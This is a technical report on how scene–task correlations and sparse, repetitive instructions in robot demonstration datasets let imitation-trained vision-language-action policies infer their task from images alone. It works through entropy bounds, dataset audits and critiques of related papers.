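# Scene–task correlations and sparse instruction diversity in robot demonstration datasets

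## What robot demonstration datasets contain and how policies learn from them

A robot demonstration dataset contains recordings of a robot arm moving, opening, stacking or wiping things, usually while a person steers it by remote control. Researchers use the recordings to train robots to follow written or spoken instructions. In many public datasets, a given arrangement of objects appears with only one or a few tasks (a scene–task correlation), and the instructions are short and repetitive. A robot trained on such data may infer its task from the camera image alone, so it is unclear how much the instructions affect its actions.

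A robot demonstration recorded in a toy kitchen, with a carrot and a pot in view, might come with the instruction "pick the carrot and place it inside the stainless steel pot", which *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) quotes as typical of a dataset called Bridge. "Put the carrot in the pot" would do as well. In Bridge's much larger successor, described in *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023), a recording has about 50 to 100 timesteps at five per second, so it lasts about ten to twenty seconds. Each timestep pairs camera images with an action of seven numbers: six for how the gripper shifts and turns, and one for whether it opens or closes. A single instruction covers every timestep. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) treats this imbalance between many images and one sentence as typical of the datasets used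 to train robots to follow language.

### How a policy learns from demonstrations

A policy is a trained model that turns images and an instruction into actions. In *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the policy receives the instruction and the first image, computes a probability for each possible action, and sends one action drawn from that distribution to the robot. It repeats this with a new image three times a second until it outputs a stop signal or reaches a time limit.

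Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning. Write v for the images, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action, and π(a | v, ℓ) for the probability that the policy gives to an action. Training then adjusts the policy to minimise

−Σ log π(aₜ | v₀, …, vₜ, ℓ),

where the sum runs over every timestep of every demonstration. A term is small when the policy gives high probability to the action that the operator took at that moment. If the operator moved the gripper left towards the carrot, training raises the probability of moving left, given that image and that sentence. Other teams score the same comparison differently: Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, penalise the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action. In both versions the instruction is an input, and the score depends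 only on the actions.

RT-1 is a fairly small network, with 35 million parameters, that receives the instruction as a numerical summary from a separate, pretrained language model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead starts as a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text, and is then trained further on robot demonstrations. Wanna and colleagues distinguish two ways to make this network produce actions. Some developers add action symbols to its vocabulary, so that it outputs movements the same way it outputs words. Others attach a second network, called an "action expert", that generates the motion. *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey by Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), puts VLAs in their own category because a single model handles language, perception and control.

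The pretrained network is useful because it can already match the word "carrot" to a picture of one. But it has not been trained to control an arm, so it has to learn how words relate to motions largely from the demonstrations.

### Scene, skill, task and instruction

This report distinguishes between scenes, skills, tasks and instructions. A scene consists of the objects and furniture in front of the robot before it acts, their layout and the viewpoint, but not the goal. Walke and colleagues define a skill as a group of recordings with similar motions, such as pick-and-place or sweeping, possibly with different objects. They define a task as a group of recordings that correspond to a similar instruction. Putting a carrot in a pot and putting an eggplant in a pot therefore use the same skill but are different tasks. An instruction is the wording itself, and several wordings can describe the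 same task.

Other teams define tasks differently, so comparing their headline figures can be misleading. Brohan and colleagues count each distinct instruction as a task, which gives 744 tasks for RT-1. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, count unique verbs and report 86 for a dataset that is in most respects more varied. Their comparison table lists only two verbs for RT-1, which is hard to reconcile with the picking, knocking over, opening and closing in Brohan and colleagues' own list. For BridgeData V2, the table's count is instead higher than the developers' own, with 82 verbs compared with 13 skills.

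The meaning of "scene" also varies. Khazatsky and colleagues count a new scene only when the robot's workspace changes substantially, such as when they wheel the robot to another corner of a kitchen, and not when they put new objects on the same counter. One of their scenes can therefore contain many scenes in the narrower sense. A high scene count also doesn't show how many tasks occur with each arrangement of objects, which determines whether a policy can infer the task from the image alone.

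### The datasets and test beds

Five collections recur throughout the research. The largest in scope, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in one format. An "embodiment" is a type of robot body. The researchers pooled the datasets because single datasets are often narrow, covering one environment, one set of objects or a small range of tasks. Most of the skills in the pool are still forms of pick-and-place.

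| Dataset | Demonstrations | Collection | Scenes | Variety, by the developers' own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million | pool of 60 datasets, 22 embodiments | 311, as Khazatsky and colleagues count | 527 skills, 160,266 tasks |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 | 50,365 by human operators, 9,731 by a scripted program | 24 environments | 13 skills |
| RT-1, or Fractal | about 130,000 | human operators, 13 robots, 17 months | 2, as Khazatsky and colleagues count | 744 instructions |
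| DROID | 76,000 | human operators, 50 people, 12 months | 564 | 86 verbs |
| Language Table | 594,000 (413,000 real, 181,000 simulated) | continuous human steering, cut into pieces afterwards | one kind of board with eight blocks | no fixed list of tasks |

Most of BridgeData V2 comes from seven toy kitchens. The first version also used toy kitchens, and *Bridge Data* (2021) explains that children's play sets suit small robots, cost little and survive rough handling, yet still resemble a household. That version had 7,200 demonstrations of 71 predefined tasks. For the second, Walke and colleagues instead had operators perform any feasible task, one after another, in a kitchen with, for example, several food items, some utensils and a drawer. After every 50 recordings, the operator swaps the objects and moves the cameras and the workspace. The developers say this procedure is meant to make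 a policy attend to the task specification, because the first image does not determine the task.

RT-1 names both a policy and its training data, which later papers often call Fractal. RT-1's operators worked in "robot classrooms", partial copies of office kitchens, where software chose the next instruction and gave them directions for rearranging the scene. DROID also used software to choose tasks. After moving the robot to a new place, the operator entered all the tasks that the place allowed, and the software picked one at random for each recording. An operator typically made up to 100 recordings in a scene, about 20 minutes of data, before moving on.

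Language Table has the simplest setting of the five, a smooth board with eight coloured plastic blocks. Lynch and colleagues had operators push the blocks around in sessions of about ten minutes, loosely following prompts such as making a square. Annotators later marked short segments of the video and wrote an instruction for each.

Much of the testing happens in simulation. For *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Later work mostly reports four suites of ten tasks: Spatial (which of two identical bowls to move), Object (which grocery item to put in a basket), Goal (what to do with a fixed set of objects) and Long (longer, mixed tasks). Only Goal puts all ten tasks in one scene, which contains a cabinet, a stove, a wine rack, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and a box of cream cheese (*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and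 Collaborative Play*, 2026). Its instructions include "turn on the stove", "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" (*Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning*, 2025), and the opening image does not show which one the robot has been given.

SimplerEnv simulates common real robot set-ups, and *Chain of World* (2026) notes that results in it correlate strongly with results on real robots. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) train on real recordings from BridgeData V2 and RT-1. They use four SimplerEnv tasks, including putting a carrot on a plate, as an out-of-distribution test, meaning that the conditions differ from those in the training data. They also use 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. The RoboCasa training and test scenes are very similar, so this test is in distribution.

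### Why operators repeat one task in a fixed scene

Lian and colleagues write that in most robotic datasets an operator performs a specific task repeatedly in a fixed scene. This is too strong for the large collections, since the teams that collected BridgeData V2, RT-1, DROID and Language Table all took steps to mix tasks. It fits smaller datasets better, including those that laboratories record to adapt a general policy to a few tasks of their own. *Multiple Interactions Made Easy (MIME)* (2018) documents such a protocol. Each participant received one task and demonstrated it several times with a variety of objects before moving on to another. The resulting dataset contains 8,260 demonstrations of 20 tasks.

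Part of the explanation is the time it takes to reset the scene. Once the carrot is in the pot, someone has to take it out before the next attempt. *Traj2Action* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for 1,003 robot demonstrations, recording took 300.6 minutes and resetting took 277.6 minutes, or about 18 and 17 seconds per demonstration. Nearly half of the operators' time therefore went to resetting. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports a higher total of about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets.

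*Lucid-XR* (2026) compares collecting demonstrations on a real robot with collecting them in simulation. Resetting the real scene involves replacing the object by hand, moving the gripper and making safety checks, while in simulation the operator presses a button. In 30-minute sessions on three tasks, participants collected roughly twice as many demonstrations in simulation. Zhou and colleagues' timings would predict about the same ratio, though steering a virtual arm differs from steering a real one in other ways. Real-world collection is also tiring because operators must keep switching between controlling the robot and rearranging the scene, as *DexHub and DART* (2024) describes at some length. Automation has not removed the problem. As late as September 2026, *REVOLVE* (2026) described resetting as still highly dependent on human labour.

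Changing the scene takes even more work. For each move, DROID's data collectors had to transport the robot, choose new camera positions, calibrate the cameras with a checkerboard and list the possible tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) say individual datasets are narrow because scenes and viewpoints are hard to vary between recordings and because developers usually fix the skills in advance.

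The effort of resetting explains why demonstrators keep the same scene better than it explains why they repeat a single task. Switching tasks does add some overhead, since a task list drawn up beforehand often requires a separate reset procedure and success criterion for each behaviour, as Lynch and colleagues point out. But Walke and colleagues avoided most of this overhead by not resetting at all. To speed up collection, they began each task with the objects wherever the previous task had left them. Mixing tasks within a scene therefore need not be slower, so there must be some other reason that demonstrators repeat one task.

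Robot datasets reflect the purpose they were recorded for. Robot learning long relied on data that teams gathered for the particular tasks their robot was to perform. A policy with one task can do without instructions, but it needs many repetitions from slightly different starting positions to learn a reliable grasp. Of the twelve earlier datasets in Khazatsky and colleagues' comparison, four contain no language instructions. Wanna and colleagues observe that the datasets in Open X-Embodiment were not made for training generalist VLAs, and that language in many of them was an auxiliary signal. Even in LIBERO, where a sentence describes every task, Liu and colleagues found that encodings of the full task descriptions worked no better than encodings of task identifiers. The policies only had to distinguish the tasks, and an arbitrary label was enough for that.

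VLA developers have since used such recordings more ambitiously, to train a single policy that does whatever its user asks. The instruction then has to determine which of the several tasks possible in a kitchen the policy performs. But if the carrot and the pot appeared with only one task during training, the image was enough to identify the task, and a policy could learn to match the operator's motions without using the instruction.

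## Why an imitation-trained policy can do without the instruction

Several teams have used information-theoretic inequalities to bound how much a policy can gain from an instruction when the image already reveals the task. Some of their papers draw stronger conclusions than the inequalities support.

### Entropy and conditional mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

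H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. H(ℓ | v) is therefore the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the image v. Assume for now that each task has a single fixed wording, so that uncertainty about the instruction and uncertainty about the task are the same thing. Three kinds of scene then give the following values:

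- If the scene always has the same task, H(ℓ | v) is 0 bits.
- If it has four equally frequent tasks, each has probability 1/4 and contributes 1/4 × 2 bits, for a total of 2 bits.
- If it has two tasks in proportions of 95% and 5%, the total is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits.

The last scene has two tasks, but its entropy of 0.29 bits is much closer to the 0 bits of a single task than to the 1 bit of an even split. A policy that always performs the more common task is right 95% of the time without any instruction.

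Conditional mutual information measures how much the instruction reveals about the action beyond what the image already reveals:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ).

The first term is the uncertainty about the operator's action given only the image, and the second is the uncertainty given both the image and the instruction.

### The bound on what an instruction can add

Lian and colleagues observe that this quantity can never exceed H(ℓ | v). The derivation starts from the joint uncertainty about the action and the instruction, given the image. One can add it up in either order, action first or instruction first:

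H(a | v) + H(ℓ | v, a) = H(ℓ | v) + H(a | v, ℓ).

Moving one term across each way gives

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).

The left side is I(a; ℓ | v). On the right, H(ℓ | v, a) is the uncertainty about which sentence from a list applies, and that cannot be negative. Therefore

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If the image already determines the sentence, the right side is zero and the sentence adds nothing about the action.

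Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, translate the bound into training loss. They assume that H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε. The lowest average that any policy can reach on the behavioural-cloning loss, −log π(a | v, ℓ), is H(a | v, ℓ), when its probabilities match those in the data. For a policy without the instruction, the lowest value is H(a | v). The gap between the two is I(a; ℓ | v), so

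L(with instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(with instruction) + ε.

With one task per scene, ε can be zero, and the best image-only policy does as well as the best policy overall. In the 95/5 scene, the best image-only policy is at most 0.29 bits worse per action.

These figures assume a logarithmic loss, which many VLAs do not use. Xu and colleagues' model, for example, has an action expert that generates motion by diffusion (gradually removing noise from a random motion). When the image fully determines the instruction, an image-only policy can match one that uses the instruction under any loss, because the instruction adds no information. Otherwise, the penalty for ignoring the instruction depends on the loss. Suppose the loss is squared distance and two tasks require movements a distance d apart. In the 95/5 scene, the best image-only policy moves 5% of the way from the common movement towards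 the rare one, and its extra error is 0.0475d², compared with 0.25d² for an even split.

A small average loss can also go with failure on particular requests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, write out what a policy without the instruction learns. Leaving aside the readings of the robot's own joints, it is a mixture of the behaviours for all the tasks that occur in the scene:

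p(a | v) = Σ p(a | v, task) p(task | v).

A policy that reproduces this mixture effectively picks a task at random, in the training proportions. If users' requests follow the same proportions, it performs the requested task 90.5% of the time in the 95/5 scene and 25% of the time with four equal tasks. In the 95/5 scene, a policy that always performs the common task would match the request 95% of the time, but it would fail every request for the rare one.

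Averaging over scenes hides failures in the same way. If 99 of 100 scenes have one task each and the last has four equally common tasks, the average entropy is 0.02 bits. An image-only policy would then reach nearly the lowest possible training loss but still fail three-quarters of the requests in the last scene.

### Pooling datasets from different laboratories

Generalist policies train on pools such as Open X-Embodiment, where a policy can infer the laboratory, and from it the task, using features irrelevant to the task. Xing and colleagues model this with task-relevant factors u, which include the instruction and the position of the target object, and irrelevant factors w, which include the camera viewpoint and the background. They pool two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no values of u or w, and assume that u and w are independent within each.

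For example, one laboratory might film from the left and move vegetables, while another films from the right and opens drawers. The viewpoint then identifies the laboratory, and so does the task. Which of two equally likely laboratories made a recording is exactly one bit of information. By the independence assumption, u and w share nothing else, so I(u; w) is 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of H(u) and H(w) to get a normalised value between 0 and 1. In the pool, each of those entropies is the mean of its values in the two sub-datasets, plus the one bit for the laboratory. The result is

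normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(w₁) + H(w₂) is the total entropy inside the sub-datasets.

If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1, meaning the viewpoint and the task determine each other. If each records four equally frequent tasks from four equally frequent viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8 bits and the value falls to 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude that low diversity inside sub-datasets strengthens spurious correlations.

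However, the normalised value is a poor guide to whether the instruction is redundant. The shared information is one bit whatever C is, so increasing C only increases the denominator. In the example with four tasks and four viewpoints, someone who knows the viewpoint is still 2 bits uncertain about the task, so the instruction is useful. If each laboratory instead records a single task from sixteen viewpoints, C is still 8 bits and the normalised value is still 1/3, but every viewpoint now identifies the task, so the instruction is redundant. Additional viewpoints may make the association harder for a network to learn, but only additional tasks make the instruction more informative.

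A second proposition covers sub-datasets that share some values. Let O be the overlap: the fraction of each sub-dataset's recordings that have shared values of u, plus the same for w, added over both sub-datasets. O runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. Xing and colleagues' upper limit on the normalised value is equivalent to

(4 − O) / (C + 4 − O),

which falls to zero when the overlap is complete. This limit does not hold in general. Suppose that both laboratories record both tasks from both viewpoints, but the first uses the left camera in 95% of its recordings and moves vegetables in 95%, while the second favours the right camera and drawers just as strongly. The overlap is complete, so the limit is zero, yet the normalised mutual information is about 0.55. The proof in effect assumes that both laboratories use each shared value equally often. A few recordings of the other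 laboratory's task therefore do much less to weaken the correlation than the formula implies.

Xing and colleagues also assume independence within each sub-dataset. They consider this approximately valid because laboratories collect data under controlled conditions, but they found exceptions in Open X-Embodiment. In the Berkeley AutoLab UR5 dataset, people's activity changed the background over time, and those changes coincided with changes of task. The CMU Stretch dataset consists of separate scenes with different tasks. Language Table also splits into visual clusters, but only because of occasional lighting changes that are unrelated to the task.

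If u and w are not independent within the sub-datasets, they share information beyond the one bit that identifies the laboratory, so the formula understates their correlation. More variety can then increase the correlation. For example, if a laboratory gives each of ten tasks its own camera position, its viewpoints become more diverse, but each one identifies a task.

### Why training might favour the image

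None of these results shows that a trained policy will ignore the instruction. With one task per scene, a policy that looks for a carrot because the sentence mentions one has the same training loss as a policy that moves any carrot it sees. Because learning to depend on the instruction does not increase the loss, Lian and colleagues go too far when they write that a near-zero H(ℓ | v) theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence of actions on language beyond what the image captures. Something about training other than the loss must determine which policy the model learns.

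*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* argues that training ends at the image-only policy because that policy is simpler. Xu and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, give a more careful version of the premise, in which gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights to lower the loss) is biased towards the simpler policy when the action expert starts from random weights.

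A policy that ignores the instruction is simpler in that it has fewer inputs, but it may not be easier for a network to learn. The policy has to analyse the image anyway to locate the carrot, so it soon has visual features that could also identify the task. But a fixed instruction is an unusually consistent cue, because it is identical at every timestep of every recording of the task, while the image changes with the lighting, the object positions and the arm. A network might well learn to distinguish ten sentences more easily than ten kitchens. Ease of learning also depends on the initial weights, since an action expert that starts with random weights lacks the pretrained model's links between words and objects.

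Xing and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. They cite earlier work to say that networks learn simple patterns first, and hypothesise that networks prefer cues with higher variance. In Open X-Embodiment, they find that sub-datasets lie further apart in visual features than in text features. Their account implies that policies trained on Open X-Embodiment would favour visual cues.

They support the hypothesis with a linear model, which predicts the action y as ω₁u + ω₂w + b. If both weights start at zero and the loss is squared error, the first gradients are

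−2 Cov(y, u) and −2 Cov(y, w).

Moving the two sub-datasets t times further apart in w, with everything else fixed, makes the second gradient about t times larger. Suppose the correct action is +1 in one sub-dataset and −1 in the other, with u equal to +1 or −1 and w equal to +10 or −10. Either factor alone would predict the action perfectly, but the first training step changes the weight on w ten times as much as the weight on u, and this ratio stays the same throughout training. At the end, w supplies about 99% of each prediction. If a test combines u = +1 with w = −10, the model outputs about −0.98, close to the action of −1 that accompanied w = −10 in training.

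This example shows that training can favour an irrelevant cue over an equally predictive relevant one. But the result depends on the scale of the inputs. If w is divided by 100, the same model relies on u instead. Deep networks rescale their features at many points, and Xing and colleagues measured visual and textual distances with different encoders, so the two distances are only roughly comparable. The linear model makes a preference for visual cues plausible, but only experiments on trained policies can establish how strong it is.

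### What counts as the same scene

The bound depends on what v stands for. If v is the exact camera frame, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero in any finite dataset, because two frames are almost never identical pixel for pixel and so practically every frame occurs with only one instruction. This is true even of LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks in one scene. A near-zero H(ℓ | v) in this sense therefore cannot explain why policies follow instructions after training on some datasets and not on others.

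Xu and colleagues come close to this problem when they justify their assumption. They argue that similar-looking frames seldom belong to recordings with different instructions, so for most frames a single instruction has nearly all the probability. In their example, a visible drawer makes it highly likely that the instruction is to open or close it. But if the two instructions are equally common, one bit of uncertainty remains unless the image also shows whether the drawer is already open.

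Scene entropy is the average uncertainty about the task within a scene, so its value depends on how researchers group frames into scenes. *RoboFollow* (2026) groups frames by the objects present, the distribution of their positions and their observable states. A grouping that is too fine or too coarse makes the value uninformative. For example, if every tabletop counted as the same scene, the entropy would be high even in a dataset where each set of objects had only one task.

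As part of an experiment with a small policy that received no instruction, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the task from the image and tested it on new episodes. From the first frame alone, the classifier identified the task 99.96% of the time in the standard setting of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. On LIBERO-Goal, it was right 8.6% of the time, when guessing among the ten tasks would give 10%.

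Fano's inequality converts such error rates into an upper limit on entropy. For RoboTwin 2.0 the limit is below 0.01 bits, compared with a maximum of 5.6 bits for 50 equally frequent tasks. Since the test frames are new, the classifier cannot succeed by memorising exact images. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the scene reveals the task. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it does not, because a better classifier might find a cue that this one missed.

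### Frames from the middle of a motion

Even in a scene with many tasks, the image usually reveals the task once the robot is under way, for example when the gripper is closing on a carrot. Suppose a scene has four equally frequent tasks, and each recording has 100 frames, of which only the first ten are ambiguous. The instruction adds at most 2 bits of information in each of those ten frames and none afterwards, which averages to at most 0.2 bits per frame over the recording. An image-only policy would therefore have only a small average penalty, even though it would start the wrong task three times out of four.

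In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore consider the information at each state. They argue that when demonstrations are collected separately for each task, language is informative for only a small fraction of the execution. To test the consequences, they took three VLAs that each succeed on more than 90% of LIBERO-Goal trials, started them on one task, and then switched to the instruction for another. The average success rate on the new task was 25% for OpenVLA-OFT, 30% for MolmoAct and 40% for π0.5.

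These policies must use the instruction at the start, because they exceed 90% success on ten tasks that share a scene. Their poor response to a later change of instruction fits the entropy argument, since no training demonstration includes such a change. But some of the failures may have a different cause. A robot already holding the wine bottle may be in a position from which no demonstration shows how to turn on the stove, so it could fail even if it registered the new instruction.

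*ReSteer* also estimated I(a; ℓ | v) for policies, by sampling a policy's actions in one state under different instructions. Across models and training methods, the estimate correlated with success after a switch (r = 0.74). In a dataset, this quantity measures how much the instruction could help to predict the operator's action, whereas in a policy it measures how much the instruction changes what the robot does. A low value in the dataset does not guarantee a low value in the policy, because a tester can give instructions that never occurred with that scene in training.

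### Why counting frames does not measure redundancy

Another common argument is that a recording has many frames but only one instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* counts the images and actions in a recording of T frames as T times more diverse than the language, and Xu and colleagues repeat this argument. *LA4VLA* (2026) notes that the ratio of frames to instructions can reach hundreds or thousands to one.

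This ratio does not measure how well the image predicts the task. Halving the recording frame rate would halve T without changing how well any scene predicts its task. Two datasets can also have the same T even if one has a single task per scene and the other has ten equally frequent tasks per scene, which gives scene entropies of 0 and 3.3 bits.

In one of Xu and colleagues' own experiments, the policy used the instruction when the scene did not determine the task, even though the recordings had many frames for each instruction. Each scene in their simulated pick-and-place benchmark contains four objects and the target is random, so the opening image leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which object to pick up. A version of their model without the pretraining they propose, or any protection for the vision-language model's weights, still succeeded in 88% of trials with familiar objects. Guessing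 would select the right object only a quarter of the time.

### Few tasks per scene and few wordings per task

So far each task has had a single wording. Once it can have several, uncertainty about the instruction has two parts:

H(ℓ | v) = H(task | v) + H(ℓ | v, task).

The first part is uncertainty about what the robot should do, and the second is uncertainty about how the annotator phrased it. This equation assumes that each sentence names only one task. If the phrasing is also unrelated to the motion, then only the first part can help to predict the action, and the bound becomes

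I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(task | v).

The table gives values for scenes in which all tasks and wordings are equally frequent.

| Tasks in the scene | Wordings per task | Uncertainty about the instruction, given the image | Most that the instruction can add about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 8 | 5 bits | 2 bits |

Eight paraphrases of "put the carrot in the pot" make the sentence hard to guess from the image, but they all call for the same motion, so an image-only policy loses nothing by ignoring them. *RoboFollow* avoids this problem by giving all paraphrases of a task the same label before it computes scene entropy.

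Much of the literature treats "language diversity" as one property. For example, *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* recommends sufficiently diverse language annotations to avoid visual shortcuts, and cites its version of the loss inequality in support. But if those annotations are paraphrases, they only raise ε. In a scene with one task and eight wordings, ε rises from 0 to 3 bits, so the inequality permits a large gap between the two policies even though the actual gap is still zero.

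The phrasing is sometimes related to the motion. An annotator who watches a recording and writes "slide the carrot slowly to the left" has described the manner and direction as well as the object, so it makes sense to count that as a separate task. Laboratories also have their own habits of phrasing. If one writes "pick" where another writes "grasp", the verb can identify the sub-dataset, as a camera angle can, and so help predict the action without describing it any better.

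Varied wording has a separate benefit that entropy does not measure. A policy trained with one sentence per task can treat each sentence as an arbitrary label, and it may then fail when a user phrases a familiar request differently. Paraphrases give it practice with different phrasings. A team can add them to existing recordings, whereas adding a second task in the same scene requires recording different actions.

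## How many tasks share a scene in public datasets

Researchers have calculated how strongly the scene determines the task for a few simulated datasets, where the design fixes which tasks go with which scene. No such figure appears to exist for the large datasets recorded on real robots. The best audit of those datasets measures a related property, the variety of their images and instructions, and the developers' accounts of data collection offer further clues.

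### Scene entropy in LIBERO and RoboFollow

*RoboFollow* computes scene entropy, for a task T and a scene S, as

H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the fraction of training demonstrations in scene s, and p(t | s) is the fraction of that scene's demonstrations that show task t. A scene is defined by each object's range of starting positions, so moving an object by a centimetre or two does not create a new scene.

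When every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with K tasks has an entropy of log₂ K bits, and its weight in the average is its share of all the tasks. For LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks, this gives the following values:

- In Spatial and Object, every task has its own scene, so the entropy is 0 bits.
- In Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so it is log₂ 10, or 3.322 bits.
- In Long, it is 0.200 bits, which is the value when two tasks share a scene and the other eight have one each.

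The average entropy across the four suites is 0.880 bits, of which Goal contributes 0.830. Of the 40 tasks, 28 have a scene to themselves, ten share one scene, and two share another. The average represents none of the suites well, because it is about the entropy of a scene with two fairly common tasks, and only one scene has two tasks.

RoboFollow's own training set has 75 tasks in six scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. In one of the 16-task scenes, several blocks stand around a red ball, a green ball and a red cylinder. The robot might have to pick up the block to the right of the red ball, or put the block in front of the cylinder behind the green ball. The entropy of the whole set is

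(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.807 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.782 bits.

A policy that always performed the same task in a given scene would match the request for 6 of RoboFollow's 75 tasks (8%) and 30 of the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites (75%).

The LIBERO figure depends on how one groups scenes. The ten Spatial tasks use the same objects and differ in where the target bowl starts, and *RoboFollow* treats each of these layouts as a separate scene. Grouping scenes by objects alone would make Spatial one scene with ten tasks and nearly double the average over the four suites, to 1.71 bits. *RoboFollow*'s grouping is better for judging what a policy can infer from the image, because the camera shows where the bowls are.

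### Tasks that a scene allows but the data leave out

Scene entropy depends on the tasks operators demonstrated, which may be far fewer than the tasks the robot could perform. *RoboFollow* blurs this distinction when it describes low scene entropy as a property of scenes that admit only one valid task. LIBERO-Object scenes have an entropy of zero, yet they allow several tasks. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) keeps a LIBERO-Object scene and the robot's position fixed, and changes only which of six objects the robot has to put in the basket. If the demonstrations had covered all six equally, the scene's entropy would have been 2.58 bits.

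*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) creates the same gap on purpose. It studies world action models, policies that also predict how the scene will change. Each scene in its controlled dataset has two instructions, but only one is demonstrated. There are three demonstrations per scene and 150 in total. The scene entropy of the demonstrations is therefore zero, but it would be one bit if both instructions were demonstrated equally often. A tester can then give the undemonstrated instruction and see whether the policy behaves differently.

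In both cases, the operators could have recorded more tasks without changing the scene. Low scene entropy in a dataset is therefore not evidence that its scenes are too simple for language to matter.

### The spread of images and instructions in Open X-Embodiment

Xing and colleagues audited 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that several developers have used to train generalist policies. They took only the first frame of each recording, because later frames usually look much the same, and converted it to feature vectors with two pretrained image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They encoded the instructions with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and scaled all vectors to length 1.

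Xing and colleagues measure the diversity of a sub-dataset by comparing pairs of its recordings, each represented by a vector. If two vectors are a distance d apart, their similarity is e^(−td²), where t controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity over all pairs. They use t = 20, which gives identical vectors a similarity of 1 but vectors only 0.5 apart a similarity of 0.007, so in effect only near-duplicates count. Diversity is therefore roughly the number of different-looking groups in the sub-dataset. For example, if a sub-dataset consists of k equally large groups of near-identical images, and the groups look very different from one another, a random pair comes from the same group with probability 1/k, so the average similarity is about 1/k and the diversity is about k.

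Xing and colleagues estimate that every sub-dataset has several orders of magnitude less visual and textual diversity than the general image and image–text datasets they used for comparison, such as ImageNet and COCO. This is true even of DROID, whose developers set out to record varied scenes.

Xing and colleagues also measured disparity, which is 1 divided by the average similarity between recordings from *different* sub-datasets. The robot sub-datasets are further apart than the general datasets when t is large, so that only close matches count, but closer together when t is small. Their explanation is that most robots sit at an indoor table, which limits how different their images can be, but each laboratory's set-up is distinctive enough that two laboratories rarely produce nearly identical images.

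A two-dimensional t-SNE map of the image vectors also shows most sub-datasets as separate clusters, and some sub-datasets split into several. t-SNE keeps similar images close together but does not reliably preserve the distances between clusters, so the disparity figures are better evidence that the sub-datasets are far apart.

The sub-datasets also share few instructions. Of 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) share any task. Xing and colleagues count tasks by their wording, so paraphrases may hide some overlaps. Most of the sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, so a minority of them supply nearly all the tasks.

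None of these figures measures how many tasks share a scene. Suppose two laboratories each have four different-looking scenes and four tasks. The first records a different task in each scene, and the second records all four tasks in every scene. In both laboratories, the images form four groups and so do the instructions, so visual and textual diversity are each about 4. But the scene entropy is 0 bits for the first laboratory and 2 bits for the second. Xing and colleagues compute diversity separately for images and for text, so their measure does not capture how the two are paired.

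The audit places some limits on scene entropy. A sub-dataset with nine tasks has a scene entropy of at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and one with a single task has a scene entropy of zero. If sub-datasets have no scenes in common, the scene entropy of their pool is the average of their scene entropies, weighted by their numbers of demonstrations, so a pool can contain 182,158 tasks and still have a scene entropy near zero.

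### Clues about the large real-world datasets

No one appears to have published a count of tasks per scene for BridgeData V2, RT-1, DROID or AgiBot World, a newer collection of over a million recordings. It also seems that no one has tested how well a classifier can predict the task from the first image in these datasets, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did for simulated ones. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* and Xu and colleagues state that the image nearly determines the instruction in most VLA datasets, but their arguments do not establish how many tasks share a scene in any particular dataset.

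The way developers collected the data suggests that the claim is too broad. RT-1's robots worked in a few kitchens and carried out many different instructions in each. *RT-H* (2024), which reuses 70,000 of the RT-1 demonstrations, counts 542 instructions in them. These all follow six patterns, such as picking up an object, knocking it over or moving it near another object. With five objects on a counter, there are five instructions to pick one up and 20 to move one near another. If all 25 were equally common, their entropy would be 4.64 bits, before counting the other patterns.

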